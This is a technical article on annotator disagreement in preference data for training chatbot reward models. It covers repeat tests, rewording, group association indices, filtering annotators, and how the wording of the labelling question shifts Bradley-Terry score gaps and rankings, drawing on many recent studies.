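Suppose ten annotators say whether a joke offends them, and six say yes. A month later the developer shows them the joke again, and six say yes again. If they are the same six, the annotators seem to hold different views about the joke, and the developer has a reason to keep the disagreement. If only about five of the ten repeat their first answer, the split is no evidence of different values. The percentages, and any kappa calculated from a single round, are the same in both cases.

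Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two datasets in which annotators chose between chatbot answers. The annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. The rest are not all differences in values, because people also disagree when a prompt is ambiguous or when their own answers vary from day to day. To narrow down the cause, a developer can ask the same person again, reword the item, check how annotators understood the question, and look for groups that answer alike.

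### Asking the same person twice

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, propose crossing agreement between annotators with each annotator's agreement with herself over time.

| | Annotators disagree with each other | Annotators agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Each repeats her own answer | Different but stable perspectives | Straightforward item |
| Many change their answers | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work | Systematic errors, or a change in values across the population |

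Researchers rarely collect the data needed to tell differences in values from noise. Among more than 80,000 papers on language technology, Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 that reported whether annotators agreed with themselves. Most of those that made the timing clear had repeated the items in the same session, so annotators may have remembered their answers.

For their own experiment, they took 50 items from each of four labelling tasks, choosing items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Sixteen people labelled all 200 items twice, two weeks apart, and repeated their own answers 74.2% of the time. The figures also allow a rough estimate, which the paper does not make, of how much of the disagreement was stable:

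$$\text{stable share} = \frac{A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{others}}}{1 - A_{\text{others}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{self}}$ is how often people give the same answer when asked again, and $A_{\text{others}}$ is how often they agree with each other. The share is 1 if everyone always repeats their first answer, and 0 if people agree with themselves no more often than with each other. If some people remembered their first answers, the true share is lower.

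| Task | Agreement with others | Agreement with oneself | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Does a phrase refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |

By this estimate, only about a fifth of the disagreement about offence was stable. The stable share was largest for the question of whether one sentence follows from another, which has little to do with values. Some annotators may have had a stricter idea of what "follows" means and stuck to it, so a stable disagreement can exist without a difference in values. The percentages probably wouldn't apply to ordinary data, since the sample was small and the items were chosen to be contentious.

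Abercrombie and colleagues also tried to validate their table, but they say the experiment failed. Two researchers labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their labels didn't match the agreement figures. These labels were a poor test of the table, though, because the two researchers barely agreed with each other on some tasks (their kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.47). The table may still be right, but it is a hypothesis about causes, so a developer shouldn't use it as a diagnosis.

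People also change their minds about chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% if they had first called one response much better and 58.6% if slightly better. A developer that records how strongly annotators prefer a response therefore already has a rough indication of which labels they would give again.

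Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, whose participants rated chatbot responses on a slider, for people who had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which a person's ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One participant greeted a chatbot with "Hello" on three occasions, received the same offer of help each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

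They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse described these in 1964, after finding that many people's survey answers on political issues changed almost at random over time. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention. For example, one participant rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and only one looked like a real but unsettled view.

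The 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. Some of the ratings may also be more reasonable than they look. Participants rated responses during conversations, so a polite reply to a thank-you may deserve a lower score if the earlier advice was bad.

With most-people labels, disagreement that persists in a repeat test doesn't necessarily reflect different values. If six annotators predict twice that most people would take offence and four predict twice that most wouldn't, all ten may share the same values and differ only in what they believe about other people.

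### Rewording the item

An annotator whose answer changes when only the wording changes may be reacting to particular words. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this with another dataset, *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States rated how harmful 150 chatbot prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

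The wording may not explain all of these differences. No annotator rated an identical prompt twice, so we don't know how much the ratings would have changed even if the wording had stayed the same. To find out, a developer could show some annotators the same wording twice and others two different wordings, then compare how often each group changes its answers.

The test also depends on the two versions meaning the same thing, and only one researcher judged whether they did. For two of the pairs, the versions' average ratings differed by about a point or less. For the reactor prompts, they differed by 15 points, with the version about ignoring alarms rated as more harmful. The word "alarms" may have swayed annotators, or they may have thought that this version described something more dangerous.

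Rewording an item is especially awkward when annotators are rating offence, because the wording is often what offends. A politely phrased insult is a different item from a crude one. For jokes and insults, rewording the question makes more sense than rewording the content.

### How annotators understand the question

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass a repeat test. Other annotators may take it to mean emotionally supportive, or practical enough to act on. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her dog has died and asks what to do now. Response A explains how to arrange a cremation, and response B mostly offers sympathy. Six annotators call A more helpful, four choose B, and each makes the same choice again a month later.

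The annotators may only be using the word differently, even though this looks like a difference in values. If the developer asked about each quality separately, all ten might say that response A is more informative and response B is more comforting. They could still disagree about whether information or comfort matters more to someone who is grieving, and that may well be a difference in values. The developer can find out only by asking them that question directly.

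Interviews and written explanations can reveal such differences in interpretation. Differential item functioning, a statistical method from educational testing, can also help. It identifies items that people from different groups answer differently even when they are otherwise similar.

Annotators can also make the same mistake repeatedly, even by their own standards. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example of two annotators who both consider sarcasm offensive. One labels "Whatever you say, boss" as offensive twice, while the other misses the sarcasm twice. A repeat test would still show a disagreement, although they have the same view of sarcasm. In another example, the annotators do differ in what they find offensive. One is offended by "You're being ridiculous" and the other isn't, and both stand by their answers when they review them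 later.

A developer can look for this kind of mistake by showing annotators their earlier labels and asking whether they still endorse them. Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four annotators judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the annotators reviewed everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose were whose. How often they rejected their own earlier work depended far more on the annotator than on the sentence pair. This suggests that annotators differed in care or strictness, though four people are too few to tell how large such differences usually are.

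Clearer definitions reduce misunderstandings, but they can also override people's everyday understanding of a concept. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount a study of violence on television whose researchers concentrated on getting annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but the study put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would do. For subjective concepts, Kraus and Kroll recommend relying on people's everyday understanding and reducing noise in other ways, such as practice rounds and short tasks. A developer studying offence could say whose reaction it wants and in what situation, without listing the words that count as offensive.

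### Looking for groups that answer alike

Suppose the four annotators who didn't mind the joke are the only four men in the group. A permutation test estimates how likely that match is by chance. The developer keeps the answers fixed, shuffles the genders among the annotators many times, and counts how often the men are again the four who didn't mind. There are 210 ways to choose four people out of ten, so this would happen in about one of every 210 shuffles. But if the developer checks 20 unrelated traits that each divide the group six to four, the chance that at least one matches this well by luck is about 9%.

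Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, apply the same idea to whole datasets. They calculate a group association index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and everyone else}}$$

They mainly measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and a version of it for pairs of people from different groups, which Pandita and colleagues also used for predicted offence. An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. A higher index means the group has something like a shared perspective. An index below 1 suggests that the important division is within the group, not between the group and outsiders. The permutation test shuffles the annotators' demographic profiles but keeps each person's answers together, so it accounts for some people being stricter than others and some items being more contentious.

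In one dataset, 104 Americans judged whether each of 350 chatbot conversations was safe. Neither age nor gender made a significant difference alone, but gender mattered in combination with race. The index was 1.26 for white men, 0.75 for white women and 0.54 for Asian women. White men agreed with each other largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". But there were only nine of them, so the result may not hold for white men in general.

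In the other dataset, about 4,300 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media posts were. People over 50 in the region that the researchers call the Sinosphere had the highest index, 2.2, even though they hardly agreed with each other. The index is the ratio of two alphas, and both were small: 0.137 within the group and 0.061 with everyone else.

The method finds only groups defined by traits that the developer has recorded, so a split between football fans and everyone else may look like individual quirks. It also doesn't show why a group differs. For example, NVIDIA used two vendors, and a permutation test could pick out annotators from the more decisive one as a distinct group even if their values were no different. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate disagreement worth keeping from disagreement caused by poor training.

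### Which prompts and traits predict ratings of harm

Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms to include many borderline prompts. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of several thousand prompts, from harmless to clearly harmful, then selected 150, favoring the middle of the range. People disagreed most about prompts of medium to fairly high harm. One of these was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

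The content of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Ratings were higher for prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or crime, and lower for those involving psychological or social harm. Annotators' own traits explained only 2%, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits. Annotators who used social media more or had experienced more online abuse gave higher ratings. Annotators who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. Some traits also affected how much weight annotators gave to particular content. The weight given to harm to children, for example, varied slightly with politics, race and sexual orientation.

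These models predict the ratings themselves, not how much annotators disagree. For example, harm to children can raise everyone's rating of a prompt without increasing disagreement. Only differences between annotators can explain why two people rate the same prompt differently, and the recorded traits explain little of that disagreement. A developer who recruits a balanced mix of ages, genders and political views may therefore still miss much of the variety in how people judge harm.

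What remains could be noise or individual views that the traits don't capture. Another result in the paper suggests that much of it is stable. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 one annotator's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.5 points, compared with 25.6 when given the group's average ratings instead. If people differed from the average only because of noise, their own ratings would not have helped. But part of the improvement may come from how people use the scale, since someone who rarely gives more than 60 points isn't necessarily more tolerant.

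### Removing inconsistent annotators

A developer who finds inconsistent annotators may want to drop them. Ghafouri and colleagues tested how this would affect the harm ratings in PluriHarms. Because the dataset has no repeated prompts, they measured inconsistency by sorting the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculating how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's ratings. A low ratio means that an annotator rates all the prompts on a theme similarly, while a ratio of 1 means that their ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes.

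The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues mistakenly describe the full gap as the shift in mean ratings from filtering.

The paper also reports that for 18.6% of prompts, filtering reverses the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. In the appendix's simulations, where five annotators vote on each prompt, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) change if only the more consistent half of annotators votes, and 11 (7.3%) change if only the less consistent half does. These add up to 28 (18.7%), which may be where the 18.6% comes from. Using a random half of the annotators would probably reverse some verdicts too, but the paper doesn't report how many.

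Even 11% is a lot if the labels determine what a chatbot refuses to do. But the new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because this measure can count careful judgment as inconsistency. Suppose two annotators rate five prompts about self-harm, ranging from a researcher's question to a request for instructions. One gives them 90, 92, 95, 95 and 98, because she thinks a chatbot should stay away from the subject. The other gives them 10, 30, 60, 80 and 95, because she thinks the details matter. If both use the whole scale for other subjects, the first will count as consistent and the second as inconsistent, even though the second might give exactly the same ratings a month later. The second annotator's average is also 39 points lower, so filtering her out would make the labels stricter.

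This could partly explain why the annotators counted as inconsistent were more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues instead take the pattern as evidence that unstable judgments bias the labels. Without repeated prompts, we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

Filtering could also remove people with unusual but real views. Ghafouri and colleagues compared two questions about objects that people use to injure themselves. In one, the user explained that they wanted to avoid the risks. The researchers expected annotators to rate this version as less harmful, and treated a clearly higher harm rating as a sign of a non-attitude. But someone who suspects that people add such explanations to trick chatbots might sincerely consider this version more harmful. The researchers concede that some of these ratings may reflect value systems they don't understand.

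The safest way to protect annotators who disagree with the majority is to weight people by how consistently they repeat their own answers. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots that act on their own initiative, has participants answer 20 of its 1,800 scenarios twice and gives more weight to those who are more consistent. Someone who disagrees with everyone else but always gives the same answer keeps her full weight. She would get a lower rater-quality score under the method Pandita and colleagues used, which is based on how much each person agrees with the others.

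Twenty repeats are very few for judging a person, however. Someone who repeats her answers 74% of the time in the long run will typically score about 10 percentage points above or below that on 20 items. In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, the annotators' rates of self-agreement had a standard deviation of only 4.3 points, and chance alone would have produced about 3, so dropping the least consistent annotators would largely have meant dropping the unlucky ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other characteristics predicted almost none of the inconsistency on their measure, so these traits are little help in identifying inconsistent annotators.

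Repeating items may therefore be more useful for finding bad items than bad annotators. If half the annotators change their answer when an item is repeated, the developer can rewrite or drop the item without dismissing anyone. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, a 5% repeat adds $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000.

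### Comparing people's reactions with their predictions

If a developer also asks annotators what percentage of people would take offence, it can learn whether the annotators are aware of a split. The classification in the table below is based on reasoning about what the two questions measure, and no study has tested it. It assumes that any split in people's own reactions has already passed the checks above.

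| | Annotators predict a split | Annotators predict near-unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Own reactions are split | Recognised value difference | Hidden value difference |
| Own reactions are united | Imagined division, or an unrepresentative pool | Shared reaction |

If six of ten annotators are offended by a joke about abortion, and nearly all ten predict that about 60% of people would be, the disagreement might reflect a difference in values that the annotators recognise. Predictions can then replace annotators' own reactions, provided the developer asks for percentages rather than a yes or no.

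Hidden differences are more dangerous. Suppose four of ten annotators privately mind a sexist joke, but all ten predict that hardly anyone would object. If the developer collects only most-people labels, the joke will look harmless. The annotators will also agree almost perfectly, so the data will give the developer no reason to investigate.

A split can also stay hidden because each side assumes that nearly everyone feels as it does. If six annotators take offence and predict that 95% of people would, while the other four predict 5%, the average prediction is 59%, which looks like an accurate prediction of a split even though no annotator predicted one. The developer would notice this only by looking at the individual predictions. If the developer asked only for a yes-or-no label of whether most people would take offence, it would see a 6–4 disagreement about a fact and might use the majority's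 label, treating the other four annotators as mistaken.

When annotators react alike but predict that the public would be split, they may be imagining a division that doesn't exist. They may also be right, if the pool of annotators is unrepresentative. For example, ten young annotators who don't mind swearing could correctly predict that a third of the public would mind it. Telling these cases apart requires a survey of the public or a more representative pool. If both reactions and predictions are nearly unanimous, as they might be for an obvious insult, it matters much less which question the developer asks.

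Three labels per item are too few to place an item in the table. If a joke offends 80% of the population, three randomly chosen people will all give the same answer 52% of the time, and people will seem to agree about the joke. A developer with so few labels could group similar items, such as all jokes about religion, and compare people's reactions with their predictions across the group.

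## How the choice of question changes the reward model

Suppose 60% of an app's users prefer notification A ("Champions! Italy are on top of the world") and 40% prefer B ("Italy beat France to win the World Cup"). The two questions can lead to very different scores for A and B, even if every annotator answers well. The figures in this part come from the Bradley-Terry formula, not from experiments.

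If a representative pool of annotators says which notification they prefer, 60% choose A. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.41.$$

Now suppose the developer asks which notification most people would prefer. Annotators who like B but know that most users don't should answer A, so perhaps 90% of them name A. The gap becomes

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 2.20,$$

and the reward model scores A as if 90% of users preferred it. The exaggeration gets worse as annotators get better at judging the public. If all of them correctly name A, no finite gap fits the labels, because the formula reaches 100% only when the gap is infinite. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) makes the same objection to treating any single choice as a certainty.

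Asking what percentage of people would prefer A avoids this. The developer can use an annotator's estimate $q$ as the target and minimise

$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's. If the estimates average 60%, the best gap is again 0.41. The estimates do have to be good, though. Chung and colleagues' crowd workers tended to put too much weight on too few answers, and an average estimate of 75% would give a gap of 1.10.

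Taking a majority vote before training exaggerates the gap further. The table assumes many similar pairs, all with the same 60–40 split among users.

| Labels | Share favouring A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Own reactions, every label kept | 60% | 0.41 |
| Own reactions, majority of three | 65% | 0.61 |
| Most people, every label kept | 90% | 2.20 |
| Most people, majority of three | 97% | 3.55 |
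| Estimated percentages, averaging 60% | 60% | 0.41 |

A shared misperception can also reverse the reward model's ranking. If only 30% of annotators realise that most users prefer A, the model scores B 0.85 points higher than A.

### When a wider gap does harm

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it gives the higher score to the response that annotators chose. Gaps of 0.41 and 2.20 produce the same result on this test because A scores higher in both cases.

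The difference affects a chatbot trained on the scores. A common training method maximises the average score minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the original chatbot. In the ideal solution, each response's original probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. If the chatbot originally wrote A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 1, it will write A 60% of the time with the smaller gap and 90% of the time with the larger one. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it will write A 98% of the time even with the smaller gap. So accurate labels don't guarantee that the chatbot's answers will match the spread of views in a population, a property that *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls being "distributionally pluralistic".

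If most-people labels stretched every gap by the same factor, the developer could correct for this by raising $\beta$. Rothschild and Wolfers' formula for American voters can be inverted to give the share of people who would name A as the majority's choice at any true level of support for A. The inverted formula suggests that the stretching could be uniform.

| Users who prefer A | Gap from own reactions | Annotators who name A | Gap from most-people labels |
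|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 75% | 1.09 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 91% | 2.30 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 98% | 3.76 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 99.6% | 5.56 |

The gaps in the last column are all about 2.5 to 2.7 times the size of the gaps from annotators' own reactions. But the ratio depends on how well people can judge the public, which is likely to vary by subject. In the first example, where 90% of annotators named A, it was 5.4.

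Suppose 60% of users prefer the shorter of two answers, and 90% of annotators know that most people do. Suppose also that 70% of users would rather not see a joke about cancer, but people hide this kind of hurt, so only 60% of annotators expect most people to mind. If the two effects add up, a reward model trained on people's own reactions scores a short answer with the joke 0.44 points below a longer one without it. A reward model trained on most-people labels scores it 1.79 points above. Raising $\beta$ can't correct this, because the labels have changed how much one quality counts relative to another.

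### Which response gets the highest score

With more than two responses, the question can change which one the reward model ranks first. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as her nationality or how she understood the question. They proved that with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of annotators who prefer a response to each of the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs of responses.

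Suppose there is a third notification, C ("The World Cup final has ended"), and the 60% of users who are Italian like A best, then B, then C. The 40% who are French like B best, then C, and can't stand A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reactions: average share of wins | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Most-people labels: average share of wins | 90% | 55% | 5% |

When annotators report their own reactions, B ranks first. A 60% majority prefers A to B, but everyone prefers B to C, which raises B's average. The fitted scores put B 0.31 points ahead of A, which implies that 58% of users prefer B to A, when only 40% do. If the developer had left out C, A would have ranked first.

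The second row assumes that 90% of annotators name A whenever it is one of the options and that all of them name B over C. A then wins. A is also the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other one head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such a winner among the known defects of Borda-like training, so this result could count in favour of most-people labels. But a developer that wants to avoid upsetting people may prefer B, because B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40% of users. Accurate percentage estimates would produce the same ranking as annotators' own reactions.

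Annotators can also exploit the Borda count. If the Italians falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and C's rises only to 50%, so A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive in general terms. Few paid annotators care enough about notifications to misreport their preferences, but organised users rating a chatbot's political answers might.

Neither question measures how much people care. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of satisfaction from reading about it and 20% gain 20 points (invented values), the average user gains 3.2 points. But a reward model trained on own-reaction labels scores the answer that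 mentions the grant 1.39 points lower than the one that doesn't. Asking annotators what percentage of users would prefer that answer gives the same result if their estimates are accurate, and asking them whether most people would prefer it widens the gap.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. If people instead rate how much they value each response, ordinary regression does recover the average, but they warn that this can also be dangerous because a few people with extreme preferences then have a lot of influence. If the hidden context works like random noise that affects all responses equally, Bradley-Terry training still ranks them by average satisfaction, so the problems arise when particular responses divide people.

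### Contested pairs in real training data

The formula predicts small gaps for contested pairs as long as the developer keeps every annotator's label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that this prediction fails in practice. Xu and colleagues cite the paper on how often annotators disagree. It analyzes the datasets MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five each). Length was the most common cause of disagreement, playing a part in 38% of the cases examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2.

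They trained Bradley-Terry models once on majority votes and once on all the individual labels, then tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. In both cases, the models favoured one response about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. Keeping all the labels made the models less confident, but apparently on both kinds of pair. On MultiPref pairs with a clear winner, for example, the average probability they gave their preferred response fell from 79% to 67%.

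The derivation and the experiment are consistent. The formula gives the best gap for a pair, or a group of similar pairs, that has many labels. A trained model has to predict the gap for a pair it has never seen, and Bradley-Terry training doesn't require it to learn which texts divide people. So a developer that switches from most-people labels to labels based on annotators' own reactions should expect smaller gaps, but not necessarily on the pairs that divide people.

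Some developers remove contested pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes how NVIDIA left out the 22% of samples on which annotators disagreed and the average preference was close to zero, because these might add noise. The resulting reward model scored 94.1 on a leading benchmark, the best result at the time. But it had few examples of pairs that closely divided annotators, and it could have achieved that score without being able to recognise such pairs well.

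### Estimating disagreement with a language model

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so they contain no direct record of disagreement. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to fill the gap with a language model. They took four datasets with single annotators' choices and had Llama 3 choose the better answer in each pair 10 times. If all 10 choices matched, the pair got a margin $m$ of 1. If they split evenly, it got 0. The researchers then trained a small reward model to minimise

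$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m),$$

which demands a wider gap when the margin is larger.

Testing the model required knowing what users in general would prefer. For each of 150 pairs of answers, three annotators estimated how many out of 10 people would prefer answer A and how many would prefer B. The averages of their estimates are most-people labels in percentage form.

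| Test pairs | Correlation without margin | Correlation with margin |
|---|---|---|
| From the four training datasets (100) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| From two other datasets (50) | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Several correct answers possible (106) | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| One correct answer (44) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The margin improved the correlation between the reward model's predictions and the annotators' estimates most on unfamiliar data and subjective prompts, though with so few pairs some of the improvement could be luck. On one of the training datasets, the correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.64. It is also not obvious why the method works. A perfectly contested pair has a margin of zero, so training treats it exactly as before.

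The 10 choices probably understate disagreement as well. The researchers asked Llama for the better answer, and for the factually correct one if the prompt was a question. They never asked it how people's choices would split. In Chen and colleagues' tests, models that gave repeated single answers matched real populations much less closely than models that estimated percentages.

The choice between the two questions matters more for testing a reward model than for training it. Padmakumar and colleagues write that asking about 10 people gives more reliable results than asking annotators for their own preference, but they give no figures. The error model supports their claim when there are three annotators, since three votes on their own preferences can only produce shares of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. But the benchmark then consists of three people's beliefs about users. If they shared a misperception,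 a reward model that had learned the same misperception would score well.

### Keeping, averaging or discarding disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared the effect of who the annotators are with the effect of how the developer handles their disagreements. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 chatbot answers to gender-related prompts, with about three people per answer. They trained seven language models directly on these ratings, without a separate reward model, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' responses.

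| How the researchers handled disagreement about toxicity | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Used one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Unanimity may have done badly partly because it left so little data, since people disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. Keeping every rating also gave the models about three times as many examples as voting did. Averaging and voting make a fairer comparison because both reduce each answer to a single label, and averaging did clearly better. Unlike a majority vote or a yes-or-no label about most people, an average rating reflects how many people dissented and how strongly.

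The raters' demographics made less difference. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants' ratings, but that doesn't mean White participants' ratings were better. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, and GPT-4o-mini's standard may be closer to that of White participants. Ali and colleagues measured whether training made the models less toxic, but a less toxic model doesn't necessarily represent its raters more accurately.

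Keeping the disagreement doesn't always help. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compares three classifiers trained to sort social media posts into hateful, offensive and normal. Three people labeled each post. One classifier learned from majority votes, one from the proportions of the three labels, and one had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, which the researchers averaged at the end. All three were right on 80–83% of the posts annotators agreed about and on only 55–58% of the others.

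This result is less discouraging than it looks, because a classifier is counted as right only if it matches a single label per post, and on a contested post that label is itself the outcome of a split vote. The classifier gets no credit for recognising that a post divides people. On posts at the border between hateful and offensive, the classifiers did differ in how confident they were when wrong. The one trained on majority votes gave its wrong answers an average probability of 71%, compared with 65% for the one trained on proportions and 50% for the one with separate outputs.

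Three labels per post are also too few to show how divided people are. Muhumuza and colleagues suspect that reward models are overconfident in the same way, but they tested only classifiers.

Choosing a single best answer can also hide that several are acceptable. A chatbot asked when Malaysia became independent could say 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 Malaysians 107 prompts on local subjects, with three answers to each. Three people judged whether each answer was acceptable. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so picking one would have discarded another that most judges accepted.

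That figure mostly reflects how lenient the participants were. They accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study therefore can't show that people converged on particular alternatives. Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model, and a reward model can score the runner-up almost as high as the top answer. That is less likely if its labels come from a forced choice about the majority. For example, most annotators might say that most Malaysians would answer 1957, and the answer 1963 would then get a low score even if nearly everyone accepts it.

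### Reward models that predict a spread

A distributional reward model replaces the single score with a range. In the simplest version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, each response has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some people love and others hate should get a large standard deviation. The other version assigns a probability to each of several possible scores.

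They tested both distributional models on Anthropic's early data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The reward models were trained without information about which question each annotator had answered. For 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model trained on this mixture preferred the harmful response. The distributional models initially did so for 31% and 32%. When the researchers instead ranked responses by a pessimistic score, near the bottom of each response's range of possible scores, the rates fell to 20% and 13%. The models' accuracy in judging helpfulness hardly changed.

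Mixed data could also be detected from the models. The text of the responses accounted for 77–89% of the variation in scores when the first version was trained on labels from one question, and for 53% when it was trained on labels from both. A developer with old data might use the same check to find out whether some annotators had answered for themselves and others for most people, although nobody seems to have tried this.

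This approach needs only one choice per pair, provided the choices come from many people. Zhang and colleagues found that a model of this type correctly predicted which response annotators preferred only 53% of the time on MultiPref, compared with 65–66% for ordinary Bradley-Terry models. Their own two versions need more detailed labels. One learns from several people's choices on each pair, including ties and whether a preference was slight or strong. The other learns from several people's ratings of each response from 1 to 5, and treats a response as divisive if it is likely to get both 1s and 5s.

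The models were tested on how often they rated a contested pair as more divisive than an uncontested one. Guessing would give 50%. Ordinary reward models scored 44–49%, the model based on choices scored 58–62%, and the one based on ratings scored 65%. The last two did better than ordinary reward models but were still far from reliable. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a newer model that also assigns a probability to each rating. It learns from pairs with one chosen and one rejected response, so the spread of those probabilities need not correspond to disagreement between people.

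Most-people labels can train a distributional model, but the spread it learns would reflect annotators' uncertainty about the majority rather than differences in people's own reactions. If the public prefers A 60–40 and 90% of annotators name A as the majority's choice, the formula implies about a fifth as much spread as own reactions would, for the same difference in means. A response that plainly splits the public 60–40 would look uncontroversial, and one that everybody likes but annotators find hard to predict would look divisive.

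### Reward models for individual users

A personalised reward model gives the same response different scores for different users. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, calculate the score for user $i$ as a weighted sum,

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

All users share the base scores $\phi_k$, but each has their own weights $w_{i,k}$. One base score might reward enthusiasm and another brevity, though the scores may not have such clear meanings after training. To prepare for users who provide only a few comparisons, the researchers train in two steps. They adjust the weights to fit some of a user's choices and test them on that user's other choices. Then they change the starting weights and the base scores so that the next adjustment will work better. Training emphasizes users whose choices are hard to predict, because otherwise the model would fit them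 poorly.

This method requires several comparisons from each person, and the developer has to know who made each one. Even a large number of most-people labels can't replace labels of each person's own preferences. If a fan in Turin and a fan in Lyon both know that most users prefer A, they give the same label whatever their own tastes, and the model learns the same weights for both. If their labels differ, one may know the public better, or both may be assuming that the public shares their taste. In the second case, the labels would contain a little information about each person's preference, but the model couldn't distinguish an unusual taste from a bad guess.

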